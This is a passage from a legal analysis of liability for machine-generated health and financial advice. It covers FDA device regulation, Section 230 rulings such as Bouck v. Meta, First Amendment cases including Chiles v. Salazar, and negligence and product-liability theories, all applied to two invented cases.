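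European law gives more weight to the maker's own description. The EU's Medical Device Regulation defines a product's intended purpose by the manufacturer's labels, instructions, promotional material and clinical evaluation. If the site's promotional material invited people to check their symptoms, that would probably be enough to make it a medical device. An outside body must usually assess software that informs diagnostic decisions, and the software's risk class rises with the harm a wrong decision could cause.

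### Chatbots for mental health

The FDA has begun to consider how to assess generative AI that treats mental illness. In November 2025, an advisory committee discussed hypothetical products such as a therapy chatbot for adults with depression. At that time the agency had authorised no generative AI device for mental health, though in 2024 it had cleared Rejoyn, a depression app that uses fixed exercises.

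Fixed exercises are much easier to test than generative models, because every patient sees material the maker has already checked. Evaluators of a generative model have to estimate how often it will respond badly to someone in crisis, which may happen only once in many thousands of conversations. They also have to decide whether the evidence still holds after the model changes.

The rules can reward companies for claiming less. A company that tests its chatbot and wants to market it as a treatment for depression has to go through FDA review. A competitor can sell a similar chatbot as a "companion" and avoid review, as long as the agency does not look closely at how people use it. Woebot, one of the best-known therapy chatbots, closed its app in June 2025, and its founder cited the cost and difficulty of meeting the FDA's requirements. The state bans on AI therapy do not solve this problem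 unless regulators apply them to products that avoid the word "therapy".

The FDA has so far left most enforcement against chatbots to the states, which Cooley attributes more to timing and limited resources than to any gap in the agency's legal authority. A publisher therefore takes some risk if it treats the FDA's limited enforcement as permission.

### What device status would change for the publisher

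A publisher whose site counts as a medical device requiring authorisation must obtain it before offering the site. The usual route for a low- or moderate-risk device with no similar device already on the market is a *De Novo* request, in which the maker submits evidence that the benefits outweigh the risks. The standard fee was about $174,000 in the 2026 fiscal year, and small businesses paid a quarter of that. Clinical testing can cost far more. A free site funded by advertising would probably close or stop answering questions about symptoms rather than pay these costs.

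Authorisation also brings continuing duties. The publisher would need a quality system, with records of how it designed and tested the product and handled complaints. It would generally have to report to the FDA within 30 days of learning that the product may have contributed to a death or serious injury. That rule would cover the reader's embolism once the publisher learned of the possible link. Today the publisher might never hear of the embolism, or might hear of it and not report it to anyone.

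Updates are a particular problem for a publisher that licenses its model from a developer. A significant change to a device can require a new authorisation, and the developer may alter or replace the model without consulting the publisher. The FDA lets makers of AI devices agree with it in advance on a plan for certain changes. To use such a plan, the publisher would need a contract that fixes the model version or gives the publisher notice and time to test a new one.

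If a publisher skips authorisation, the FDA can send a warning letter or ask a court to stop distribution. Prosecutors can also bring criminal charges, including against responsible executives. An injured reader cannot sue under the federal device statute, although the publisher's failure to seek authorisation may help show negligence under state law. Full approval can give a manufacturer protection that an unauthorised symptom checker lacks. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state claims over devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review.

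In the invented health case, the site never claimed to be a doctor, so Pennsylvania's theory would not apply, and bans on AI therapy do not cover leg pain. A medical board could argue that the muscle-strain reply was an unlicensed diagnosis, and the FDA could treat the site as an unauthorised device, but neither action would compensate the reader for the $180,000 bill. These rules do not affect the invented stock site, which gives no health advice.

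## Whether Section 230 protects publishers of machine-generated advice

In a US court, the patient in the health case could show that the site's reply was wrong, and perhaps illegal, and still lose early on, because Section 230 blocks many claims against online services over words that somebody else provided, even if the service was careless in carrying them. In this case, though, the site's own software produced the words "muscle strain". Courts have barely begun to decide how much that matters, but the wording of the statute and the first trial-court rulings on AI-written text favour the patient.

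### What the statute requires

Congress passed Section 230 in response to a 1995 New York ruling against the online service Prodigy. The judge treated Prodigy as the publisher of a user's posts accusing the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud, partly because Prodigy moderated its message boards. The ruling made it legally safer for a service to ignore its users' posts than to moderate them, and Congress wanted to reverse that.

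Subsection (c)(1) bars treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as "the publisher or speaker" of "information provided by another information content provider". Subsection (f)(3) defines a content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. Two parties can therefore be content providers of the same sentence, and a website partly responsible for creating or developing it loses protection.

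A defendant claiming Section 230 protection has to show that it runs an online service, that the claim treats it as publisher or speaker, and that someone else provided the information. Almost any website meets the first requirement. Websites usually meet the second too, because a claim that a site should have checked an answer, or not shown it, is a complaint about publishing.

Section 230 may not bar a claim that a company broke a promise. In *Calise v. Meta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let users sue Meta for breach of contract over scam adverts. The judges reasoned that a promise to combat such adverts would create a duty separate from Meta's role as publisher, California Insider reports. But the promise has to be definite, and trial judges have since rejected similar claims because Meta's terms only describe its aims. StockStream's statement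 that its AI "never invents information" comes closer to a promise, if it is part of a subscriber's contract.

Section 230 is an affirmative defence, so the defendant must prove that it applies. The Northern District of California explained in *Suddeth v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026) that a claimant can survive a motion to dismiss by alleging facts that put the defence in dispute. The defence covers state-law claims and most civil actions by public authorities, but not federal criminal prosecutions.

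### Material contribution

Most Section 230 arguments about AI concern who provided the information. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com* (2008), about a site that matched people offering rooms with people seeking them. The site required users to state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether children would live with them, then used the answers to build profiles and filter searches. Two housing groups sued it for discrimination.

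The Ninth Circuit held that the site had no immunity for its compulsory questions or for the profiles and searches built on them, but that it did have immunity for a comment box where users could write whatever they liked. A service loses protection if it "contributes materially to the alleged illegality" of the content, and the judges thought the questions did that but the comment box did not.

The court also said that a site keeps its immunity if it corrects the spelling in a user's post, but loses it if it deletes the word "not" from a post saying that someone did not steal a painting, because the site itself has made an innocent sentence defamatory. An AI summary that drops a "not" from a medical page does much the same thing.

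Losing Section 230 immunity only means that a case goes ahead. The Ninth Circuit denied Roommates.com immunity for parts of its site, but ruled in its favor in 2012 because the housing laws did not apply to choosing a roommate.

### Whether a model's words come from someone else

Baran, Kim and Halberstadter, lawyers at the firm Katten, argue for immunity by comparing generative AI with older advertising tools. Courts in California have protected tools that suggest keywords or direct adverts at likely customers, because the tools work the same way for honest and dishonest advertisers. The lawyers argue that a generative model also works the same way for everyone and that its output depends on what the user types. In 2023 Jess Miers, then at the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, made a broader argument by comparing chatbots with search engine autocomplete, which predicts words from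 a user's input and from text that other people wrote.

Autocomplete and keyword tools leave the user to write or choose the final text, while a health site's model writes the answer. If a reader accurately describes their symptoms and the answer causes harm, the harmful content came from the model, because nothing in the question was false or unlawful.

The argument that a model's output is other people's text is harder to dismiss, since models learn from pages that people wrote. A Daily Journal article on chatbot defamation expects AI companies to argue that their products merely "remix" existing information. The article contends that this defense should fail if the claimant can prove that the false information did not exist before the chatbot produced it. Law professor Eugene Volokh reasoned similarly in *Large Libel Models?* (2023) that a program that produces a damaging story from sources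 containing no such story has contributed materially to the story's unlawfulness. He was still arguing against immunity in *Can AI Libel You?*, a recorded Hoover Institution discussion from July 2026.

The invented earnings figure closely fits this reasoning, because no company filing or news story contained it. The muscle-strain answer fits less well. Thousands of web pages correctly state that a strain is a common cause of calf pain, so the site could argue that its model only repeated them. But none of those pages was about a reader who was also short of breath, and the model itself applied the common explanation to that reader.

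Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, who wrote Section 230, both said in 2023 that it does not cover generative AI, but courts give little weight to what legislators say decades after a vote. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested something similar that year during argument in *Gonzalez v. Google*, but the Supreme Court decided the case without ruling on Section 230.

Immunity also has a practical problem. When a forum user posts something defamatory, Section 230 protects the forum, but the victim can still sue the user. If Section 230 protected the health site, the "other" provider would have to be the patient who typed the question, which would make the patient the legal source of their own misdiagnosis.

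Supporters of immunity can reply that without it, companies may block health questions, as they might under New York's proposed chatbot bill. That risk is a serious reason for Congress to consider a new protection, perhaps with conditions, but it does little to justify reading the current statute as if the company had no part in creating the answer.

### Four rulings in California

The four most relevant rulings come from one federal trial court, the Northern District of California. They do not bind other courts, and three of them concern scam adverts on Meta's platforms.

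In *Forrest v. Meta* (2024), a prominent businessman sued Meta over adverts in which scammers impersonated him to sell fake cryptocurrency investments. He alleged that Meta's software helped determine what the finished adverts looked like. The judge refused to dismiss the case because Meta's part in making the adverts was in dispute, but did not find that Meta had made them.

In *Ryan v. X Corp.* (2024), by contrast, the court found that a platform keeps its Section 230 protection when it uses generative AI to moderate content, according to Crowell & Moring's *The Pipe, Not the Posts* (2026). But a moderation AI decides what happens to posts that people wrote, so the ruling gives little support to a site that publishes its own model's advice.

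*Bouck v. Meta*, decided on 24 March 2026, is the case closest to machine-written financial advice. Investors had lost money on shares in China Liberal Education Holdings in a "pump and dump", in which scammers talk up a share, sell their own holdings and let the price collapse. Adverts on Facebook and Instagram showed well-known people, including Savita Subramanian, Bank of America's head of US equity strategy, apparently inviting viewers to join groups that offered share tips. According to the complaint, at least 86 versions featured Subramanian.

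The investors alleged that the scammers had used three Meta tools. Two chose and rearranged material such as images and text, while the third, Advantage+ Creative, used generative AI to write new text and produce new images. The judge, Richard Seeborg, mentioned a test in which a Reuters journalist asked the tool for an advert about "making 10% weekly returns", a rate that would turn $1,000 into about $142,000 in a year. The tool repeated the phrase and added new lines, including a promise of steady weekly income from a "proven system". Seeborg accepted that the scammers had inspired such language but called it "still the creation of Meta", according to extracts in The Volokh Conspiracy's *No § 230 Immunity for Meta's AI-Generated Ads* (2026). He let the claims for negligence, unjust enrichment and aiding and abetting fraud go ahead.

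On the same day, Seeborg dismissed *Suddeth v. Meta*, a suit over a similar scheme. The claimants were financial professionals whose names and faces scammers had used to promote Pheton Holdings, whose shares lost about 90% of their value within minutes. They alleged that the scammers made the adverts and Meta's algorithms spread them. Seeborg held that Section 230 protects this kind of promotion, because the tools were neutral and the scammers alone had chosen to lie. He gave the claimants 21 days to amend their complaint.

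The two results differ because the complaints made different allegations about who wrote the adverts. *Bouck* is the more worrying ruling for an advice publisher. The stock site is in a worse position than Meta was because a human scammer gave Meta's tool a fraudulent idea, whereas no outsider gave the stock site's model the false earnings figure.

Lawyers disagree about how far *Bouck* goes. Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* suggests that, on one reading, the statute protects a model that repeats a user's text word for word but not one that adds something new. Baran and colleagues object that Seeborg did not need to call the text Meta's creation. He could have held only that Meta contributed to it, which they think would usually require claimants to prove that Meta knew of the wrongdoing. *Meta's AI assistance to advertisers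 defeats Section 230, court says* (Tushnet, 2026) mainly criticises a separate part of the ruling, on what Meta knew. Seeborg gave no weight to Meta's point that software had reviewed the adverts, and Tushnet thinks this penalises companies for screening adverts automatically instead of leaving them unscreened.

### How the *Bouck* investors lost anyway

On 11 June 2026 Seeborg dismissed the investors' suit under SLUSA, the 1998 statute under which Schwab's robo-adviser clients also lost. The investors had avoided Section 230 in March by arguing that Meta helped write false statements, but that argument made their suit the kind of class action SLUSA bars. In July another judge in the same district followed this reasoning and dismissed two more suits, *Daigneau v. Meta* and *Irving v. Meta*.

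An appeal in *Bouck* would probably be decided under SLUSA, so the appeals court might never review the ruling on Section 230. The investors could bring a federal fraud claim under Rule 10b-5 instead, but it would be hard to prove.

SLUSA is less of a threat to the subscriber in the stock case, who can sue alone for the $20,000. It applies to suits seeking damages for more than 50 people and to class actions brought for unnamed investors. If one in a hundred of the site's 5,000 subscribers lost money and all of them sued by name, the statute would not apply to the 50 claimants, but one more would bring the whole group under it.

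### Appeals and rulings on algorithms

Defendants in the western states who lose an early Section 230 argument must now generally wait to appeal. On 10 August 2026, Judge Nguyen (2026), writing for a Ninth Circuit panel in *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, held that Meta could not immediately appeal a trial judge's refusal to apply the statute. EPIC, a digital rights group that had supported the claimants, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the panel did not decide whether the refusal was right.

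Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*, calls the decision misguided because services will have to fight long and expensive cases before they can appeal. Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit Rewrites Section 230 To Remove The Part That Actually Mattered* (2026) is just as critical. The criticism applies most strongly to small sites that host users' posts and have a good defence. An advice publisher has a weaker defence but faces the same costs, so a free site with only advertising income may settle the embolism claim before any appeal court considers whether Section 230 covers its model.

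Appeals courts disagree about whether Section 230 protects algorithms that recommend other people's posts. The Second and Ninth Circuits have held that it does. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the Third Circuit held that it did not cover TikTok's recommendation of a dangerous "blackout challenge" video to a child. New York's highest court ruled in November 2026 that social media services are not liable for the 2022 mass shooting in Buffalo, according to Goldman (2026), *NY's Highest Court Says Social Media Services Aren't Liable for Buffalo Shooting*.

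This disagreement would matter much less to a stock site whose software writes its notes than to one whose software picks human-written posts for each subscriber. Even a court that protects recommendations could rule against a site that writes its own notes this way, as Seeborg's two rulings on the same day illustrate.

### Chatbot cases that left Section 230 out

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), a Middle District of Florida case, does not settle whether Section 230 protects a chatbot company, because the order does not list Section 230 among the defendants' arguments. The defendants mainly argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output and that the app was not a product. Some descriptions of the case give the impression that the judge rejected a Section 230 defence. Quinn Emanuel, for instance, describes the court as declining to resolve defences based on treating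 the defendants as publishers.

Google also did not invoke Section 230 when it asked a Delaware court to dismiss a defamation suit by the activist Robby Starbuck, who alleges that Google's AI produced false claims that he had committed rape and other crimes. Google argued that he had not adequately alleged publication, malice or damages, and it assumed for the purposes of the motion that an AI's output can be defamatory (Adams, 2026, *Starbuck v. Google LLC*). Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case in July 2026.

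The companies' lawyers may think a Section 230 defence is hopeless, but there are other possible reasons for not raising it so far. A defendant can raise Section 230 later in a case, and a company with many pending suits may not want to risk an early ruling against it. Miller (2026), in *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits*, expects a suit against xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to test the statute. In that suit, three Tennessee teenagers allege that the company's Grok chatbot turned photographs of them into sexual abuse images.

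### Answers, summaries and personas

The strength of a Section 230 defence depends on how much of the harmful text the model added. The health site's defence is about as weak as there could be, because the reader only described symptoms and the model supplied the diagnosis. Its defence would be slightly stronger if the reader had asked for a note saying that the pain was a strain, since the false statement would then have come from the reader.

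A summary of other people's web pages is harder to classify. American courts have long protected ordinary search results. An Illinois judge did so again in October 2025, in a case against Google over articles that appeared in searches for the claimant's name. Courts have also protected some clumsy automated editing. In *O'Kroley v. Fastcase* (2016), a Google search result showed a man's name beside words about indecency with a child, because the source page listed his unrelated case next to one about that offense. The Sixth Circuit held that Google was immune because it had only shortened and reformatted someone else's text.

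There is a fair argument for giving the same protection to an AI summary that accurately repeats one bad medical page. The argument is weaker when the software combines several pages into a new statement. In *Riganian v. LiveRamp* (2025), a California judge held that a data company was the content provider of profiles it had compiled about people, according to Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *A Massive Roundup of Section 230 Decisions*. The argument is weaker still for the unsupported claims that Petrova described in Google's AI summaries, because it is hard to attribute a claim to sources that don't contain it. Crowell & Moring lists chatbot advice and summaries of user reviews among the uses that may fall outside the statute, and in August 2026 it said courts had yet to decide the issue.

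On Character.AI, a user creates a character by entering a name, a description and a definition, and the company's model then writes the conversation. The *Garcia* complaint alleged that such characters depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. In Pennsylvania's case over Emilie, a character presented as a psychiatrist, the company could plausibly invoke Section 230 for the phrase "Doctor of psychiatry" if a user wrote it. It would have much more trouble invoking Section 230 for the false licence number, which probably came from the model. Suing under the state's own licensing law does not take the case outside Section 230.

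### When the publisher licenses the model

The health site has one further argument that the developer lacks, because it did not build the model. It could claim that the developer is the "other" content provider and that the site only displayed the developer's words. *Blumenthal v. Drudge* (1998) supports this argument. A federal judge held that Section 230 protected AOL when Matt Drudge's gossip column contained a false story about a White House aide, even though AOL had paid for the column, promoted it to subscribers and could edit it.

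If a court accepted the comparison, the patient would have to recover the $180,000 from the developer. But the comparison is imperfect, because Drudge decided what to write, while a website that uses a licensed model normally writes the instructions that govern the model's answers and sends it each user's question. Developers' terms also tend to give customers the rights in the output, which makes it awkward for a customer to claim that the words are someone else's. Under the phrase "in whole or in part", a court could treat both companies as creators, and that seems the likelier result if the site designed the service to name causes for symptoms.

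The stock site's argument would be weaker still, because it chooses the companies, commissions every note and sells the notes as its own product. It would have a reasonable defence only for an error it copied unchanged from another source, such as a wrong figure in a news agency's story.

### The Munich ruling and European hosting rules

European law has no equivalent of Section 230. Under Article 6 of the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service is not liable for illegal information it stores at a user's request if it does not know about the information or removes it quickly after finding out. UK law has a similar hosting rule. Under Section 230, an American service generally keeps its immunity even after it receives a complaint.

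The European rule fits machine-written advice poorly because the site isn't storing an answer that a user provided. The Regional Court of Munich used related reasoning in May 2026, when it issued a temporary injunction against Google. According to Techdirt, AI Overviews had falsely linked two Munich publishers to scams and subscription traps by confusing them with other companies, and had made connections that appeared in none of the linked pages. The publishers had first complained to Google but didn't get an adequate response.

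DeVerna and colleagues explain that the judges treated the summaries as Google's own statements because the software evaluates, combines and rewrites material. The protections for ordinary search results therefore did not apply. The court also rejected Google's argument that telling users to check the results relieved it of responsibility. The ruling is a limited guide to the two invented cases because it is a temporary order to stop repeating false claims, not an award of damages, and the Berlin ruling days later went the other way.

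### Bills to exclude AI

In June 2023 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, which would have removed the Section 230 defence for claims over a service's use or provision of generative AI. Hawley tried to pass it by unanimous consent that December, but Senator Ted Cruz objected, and the bill lapsed when that Congress ended in January 2025.

Later proposals have gone beyond AI. In December 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Lindsey Graham introduced a bill that would repeal Section 230 two years after enactment, giving Congress that long to agree on a replacement. Like the RISE Act, the bill must pass by January 2027. In August 2026 Techdirt still described reform and repeal as talk, and complained that the courts were doing more than Congress to weaken the statute.

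A narrow bill on AI would save claimants from having to argue about material contribution, but it would need to define carefully which claims it covers. If it covered every claim that "involves" generative AI, a forum could lose its immunity for a human user's post because software had translated it or corrected its grammar. A better version would remove protection only for the words the service's own model added, which is close to what Seeborg held in *Bouck*.

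Section 230 is unlikely to defeat the claim in either of the two invented cases. In the stock case, the site's model made up the earnings figure, so no other provider supplied it. In the health case, the model generated the diagnosis, and the site's best remaining argument is that the model's developer was responsible for it. That argument would shift the $180,000 claim to the developer rather than defeat it.

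## Whether free speech law protects automated advice

A publisher that cannot use Section 230 can still argue that the First Amendment protects what its model wrote. The First Amendment protects a speaker's own words from the state, and Congress cannot change it by statute, as it can Section 230. It also limits private suits, because a court that awards damages for speech uses state power to punish it. A publisher can therefore raise it as a defense against an injured reader, a medical board or a securities regulator.

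The two defences are hard to combine, because a company that relies on Section 230 attributes the words to another party, while a company that claims a speaker's rights accepts them as its own. A court that hears the free speech defence has to decide whether a model's output is speech and, if so, whose. It also has to decide whether the licensing rule or damages award restricts that speech or something else, such as professional conduct or product design.

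### The *Garcia* ruling

Character Technologies, the company sued over a teenager's suicide in *Garcia*, argued that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words, and avoided calling itself the speaker. According to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*, the company quoted Justice Antonin Scalia's remark that the First Amendment "is written in terms of 'speech,' not speakers". The mother's lawyers responded by citing a 1983 appeals court ruling about Blackie the Talking Cat, in which the judges refused to hear a free speech claim on the cat's behalf.

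In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, but she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the output was speech, AP reported. She wrote that the defendants had failed to explain why "words strung together by an LLM" are speech, Brittain reported in *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide*.

Goldman's *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* objects that stringing words together is what speech means. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) criticises Conway for relying on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's separate opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). Barrett asked whether a platform makes a human editorial choice when its software selects or removes other people's posts, whereas a chatbot writes new text. These criticisms are persuasive on whether the output is speech, but they do less to settle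 whose rights are at stake. Goldman thinks Character AI gave up some of its best arguments by not claiming to be the publisher.

In July 2025, Conway refused to allow an immediate appeal, as Rinkerman notes, and the parties settled in January 2026. No appeals court reviewed her ruling, and she never reconsidered the question with evidence before her. The ruling does not bind other judges.

In *Walters*, the Georgia case over ChatGPT's false statements about a radio host, the judge, by contrast, applied the "actual malice" rule, under which a public figure must prove that a defendant knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. Dobson Santiago (2026) points out in *The Listener's First Amendment* that this rule is itself a First Amendment protection, so the judge in effect treated the output as a publisher's speech without discussing whether it was.

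The next ruling could come from a suit over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. A victim's widow alleges that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack, and she has told a federal court that free speech law cannot protect OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*. OpenAI replies that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone.

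### Advice to strangers

Judges have much more experience with people who advise strangers without a required state licence. They long relied on a test that Justice Byron White proposed in *Lowe v. SEC*, the newsletter case. White thought that someone who personally takes charge of a client's affairs and exercises judgment for that client is practising a profession, which the state may license. He regarded a licensing rule as a restriction on speech if that relationship was absent.

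*CFTC v. Vartuli* (2000) is the most useful of these cases for software. A company sold a program called Recurrence, which told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The company exaggerated the profits and marketed the program as a system to follow without second-guessing. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the federal futures regulator, argued that the company had to register as an adviser. The Second Circuit agreed and rejected the free speech defence because customers were meant to obey the signals mechanically, which made the signals more like commands to a machine than an attempt to inform or persuade.

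That reasoning would cover a service that sends bare "buy" and "sell" alerts, and even more clearly software that trades in a customer's account. It does not easily cover the stock site's notes, which give subscribers reasons to weigh. Some people may follow a chatbot's advice just as mechanically, but Recurrence's sellers had encouraged their customers to do so. A stock site that told subscribers to copy its picks without thinking would be closer to *Vartuli*.

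Steve Cooksey, a North Carolina man with type 2 diabetes, wrote a blog about his low-carbohydrate diet, answered readers' questions in an advice column and offered paid coaching. The state dietetics board sent him a copy of his web pages marked up to show what he could not say without a licence, and he changed the site. In *Cooksey v. Futrell* (2013), the Fourth Circuit let him sue because the board's warning had led him to censor himself, but it did not decide whether the licensing law was constitutional. Under this ruling, a company that received a similar letter about its chatbot could challenge it without waiting for a prosecution.

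In *Rosemond v. Markham* (2015), a federal judge ruled for John Rosemond, a newspaper columnist licensed as a psychologist in North Carolina. Rosemond had answered a letter from parents about their teenage son. Kentucky officials ordered him to stop because he had given personal advice in the state and called himself a family psychologist without a Kentucky licence. The judge reasoned that Rosemond had no professional relationship with the parents and that his title was true.

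The health site could make the same argument, because it also answered a stranger's question once and never took the person on as a patient. But thousands of people could read Rosemond's reply as general commentary on raising teenagers, while only one person saw the site's answer, "muscle strain". No injured family was suing Rosemond, so the judge did not have to consider compensation for bad advice.

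*Hines v. Pardo* (2024) concerned private, tailored advice. Ronald Hines, a retired Texas veterinarian with a disability, advised pet owners by email and telephone, often for free. Texas disciplined him because he had not physically examined the animals. The Fifth Circuit ruled against him in 2015, treating the rule as a regulation of professional practice. After the Supreme Court rejected a separate category of "professional speech" in 2018, he sued again and won. The court held that Texas was regulating his speech and that the rule failed even *intermediate scrutiny*, a mid-level test that requires real evidence of the harm a rule prevents and a reasonable fit between the rule and that harm.

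*Hines* helps a chatbot operator more than *Rosemond* does, because it protected individual advice given in private. But Hines was a trained, licensed vet, and Texas could not show that his emails had hurt any animals. A state defending a restriction on medical chatbots could offer evidence that chatbots had misdiagnosed people, and it would be regulating a service with no licensed adviser.

### *Chiles v. Salazar*

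The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) now governs the line between speech and professional conduct. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor, works only through conversation. Colorado barred counsellors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but allowed them to offer acceptance and support. The lower courts treated the law as a regulation of treatment that affected speech only incidentally, and upheld it under *rational-basis review*, which requires little more than that a law make sense.

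The Supreme Court reversed on 31 March 2026 by eight votes to one. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that speech does not become conduct because a state calls it "treatment", and that a professional licence does not reduce a speaker's protection. A law that restricts speech because of its content normally faces *strict scrutiny*, under which the state must show a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule. Colorado's law went further by favouring one viewpoint. The state can still regulate speech that is part of unlawful conduct or that accompanies physical treatment, for example by requiring surgeons to explain the risks of an operation.

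Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissenting, argued that therapy is medical care delivered in words. Justice Elena Kagan joined the majority but wrote separately, with Justice Sonia Sotomayor, that a law restricting health advice without taking sides would raise a "different and more difficult question". Illinois's ban on AI therapy is much closer to that kind of law than to Colorado's, because it applies whatever opinion the chatbot expresses. At least three justices, including Jackson, therefore seem open to a less strict test for such bans, two short of a majority.

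*Chiles* may help injured readers who sue chatbot companies. Colorado had compared its law to malpractice suits, and Gorsuch answered that a malpractice claimant must prove a breach of duty that caused an injury. He said that requiring such proof can leave enough room for protected speech. The health reader would have to prove much the same things to win the $180,000 in negligence. The ruling is less helpful to a medical board that wants to fine a site for an answer that hurt nobody.

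### Licensing rules after *Chiles*

In August 2026, the Third Circuit ruled in favour of New Jersey's telehealth licence rule, which doctors had challenged. According to the Institute for Justice, a libertarian law firm, the court agreed with the doctors that the rule restricted speech because of its content, but did not apply strict scrutiny because American governments were already licensing doctors' speech at the time of the Founding.

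The historical argument is stronger for some licences than for others. In *Chiles* the majority noted that the first state licensing bill for counsellors apparently dates only from 1976. Congress began regulating investment advisers in 1940, nearly 150 years after the First Amendment took effect. If other courts follow the Third Circuit, a medical board would find it easier than the SEC to defend its rules against a chatbot company, although the SEC could still rely on the much older law of fraud.

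The courts also disagree about therapists. Elizabeth Brokamp wanted to keep treating clients online in places where she had no licence. She lost in New York but won in a federal trial court in Washington, DC, where an appeal is pending, according to Reason's *Does the First Amendment protect the right to practice therapy without a license?* (2026). Her lawyers, the Institute for Justice, argue that the state cannot require a licence for any occupation that consists of speech. If they win, an AI company could use the same argument against rules on unlicensed therapy. But an ordinary licence requirement is easier to defend than Colorado's ban because it tests a person's qualifications and leaves them free to express any view.

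Charging for advice does not remove its First Amendment protection. In a challenge to a New Jersey restriction on paid advice, Judge Stephanos Bibas (2025) wrote for the Third Circuit that laws barring people from earning money by speaking must survive First Amendment scrutiny. The stock site therefore does not lose protection by charging $20 for a subscription.

A disclosure rule is the safest for a state to adopt. Courts apply a less demanding test when a law requires a business to disclose plain, uncontroversial facts in its commercial speech, and "a machine wrote this answer and no doctor checked it" seems to qualify.

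The defence is weaker outside the US. Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects expression but expressly allows restrictions that are necessary and proportionate to protect health or other people's rights. A British or German publisher therefore could not demand strict scrutiny.

### Readers' rights and competent advice

The best argument for protecting automated advice is that readers have a right to receive it. In *Virginia State Board of Pharmacy* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on advertising drug prices, partly because consumers can care more about such information than about politics. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), it protected Americans who wanted to receive foreign propaganda, even though it was doubtful that the foreign governments sending it had free speech rights. Dobson Santiago infers from these cases that readers can have a right to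 receive a model's words even if the model has no free speech rights.

This argument is strong against a law that stops chatbots from answering health questions, because such a law would block correct answers along with wrong ones, including for people who cannot afford a doctor. It is much weaker against the reader with the embolism. The company would be invoking a reader's right to information to defeat that same reader's claim, and readers have little interest in receiving a false diagnosis. The company could argue more persuasively that heavy damages might make it withdraw answers that help other people. Requiring proof of carelessness, instead of imposing liability for every error, would address much of that concern.

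The state, however, has a strong interest in competent advice. Readers usually cannot tell a good diagnosis from a bad one, which is why states test doctors and can take away their licences. A model has no licence to take away, and it can repeat the same mistake to thousands of people before anyone notices.

The absence of a human speaker gives the state's case only limited support. Software has no opinions for a government to suppress, but the company that runs it and the people who read its answers have free speech rights. The company has a stronger claim to be the speaker the more its staff shaped the answers, but evidence of that control would also help a claimant show that the staff could have prevented the error.

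Claimants can avoid part of the free speech dispute by challenging a service's design rather than its message. Conway let the *Garcia* product claims proceed only as far as they concerned defects in the app, such as missing age checks, and not the ideas it expressed. Dobson Santiago supports that distinction but concedes that a chatbot's design and its words are often the same thing. For example, a claim that the health site had no check for dangerous combinations of symptoms is about design, but it would rest on nearly the same evidence as a claim that "muscle strain" was wrong, which is about content.

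### False credentials and general information

The First Amendment gives little protection to a false claim to hold a licence. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, holding that a lie does not lose protection merely because it is a lie. But states can punish fraud and ban misleading advertising. A chatbot's invented licence number is a checkable statement of fact that can lead a sick person to trust the chatbot, and banning such claims suppresses no opinion about medicine. Fraud law usually requires intent, which a model lacks, so a state has a stronger case under a licensing statute or an advertising rule.

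General health and market information gets the most protection. A page on the causes of calf pain or a newsletter on bank shares is ordinary publishing, and judges worry that liability for mistakes would deter it. A federal appeals court reasoned this way in *Winter v. Putnam* (1991), when it refused to hold a publisher liable for a mushroom encyclopaedia.

False statements of business fact fall between these extremes. In *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985), a credit agency wrongly told five subscribers that a building firm had filed for bankruptcy, after an employee misread court records. The Supreme Court allowed the firm to recover without proving actual malice, because the report concerned a private matter and went to a small paying audience. The stock site could argue that it has 5,000 subscribers and that a listed company's earnings are a public matter. Even so, the ruling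 makes it harder to argue that every commercial report deserves the same protection as a newspaper.

In the two invented cases, free speech law probably would not block a well-proved claim for carelessness. The stock site has a strong defence against having to get a licence for its uniform notes, but a weaker one if the subscriber can prove that he lost $20,000 because it carelessly published a false earnings figure. The health site can contest a licensing order more easily than the reader's $180,000 claim, but a court that follows the Third Circuit might uphold even the licensing order.

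## Suing for harm: negligence, misrepresentation and product liability

A claimant who overcomes Section 230 and First Amendment defenses still needs a claim that fits the loss. The main choices are negligence, negligent misrepresentation and product liability. Product liability does not require proof of carelessness, but the claimant must show that a product was defective. Few judges have ruled on whether a chatbot's answer is a product, so lawyers argue from older cases about books, newspapers and maps.

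### Mushrooms, horseradish and flight charts

In 1988 two people used *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, and both ended up needing liver transplants. They sued the American publisher, which had bought finished copies from a British firm and had neither written nor edited the book. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), the Ninth Circuit rejected their claims for product liability and negligence. The court held that product liability law covers a book's paper and binding but not the ideas in it, and that publishers have no duty to check the accuracy of their authors' books.

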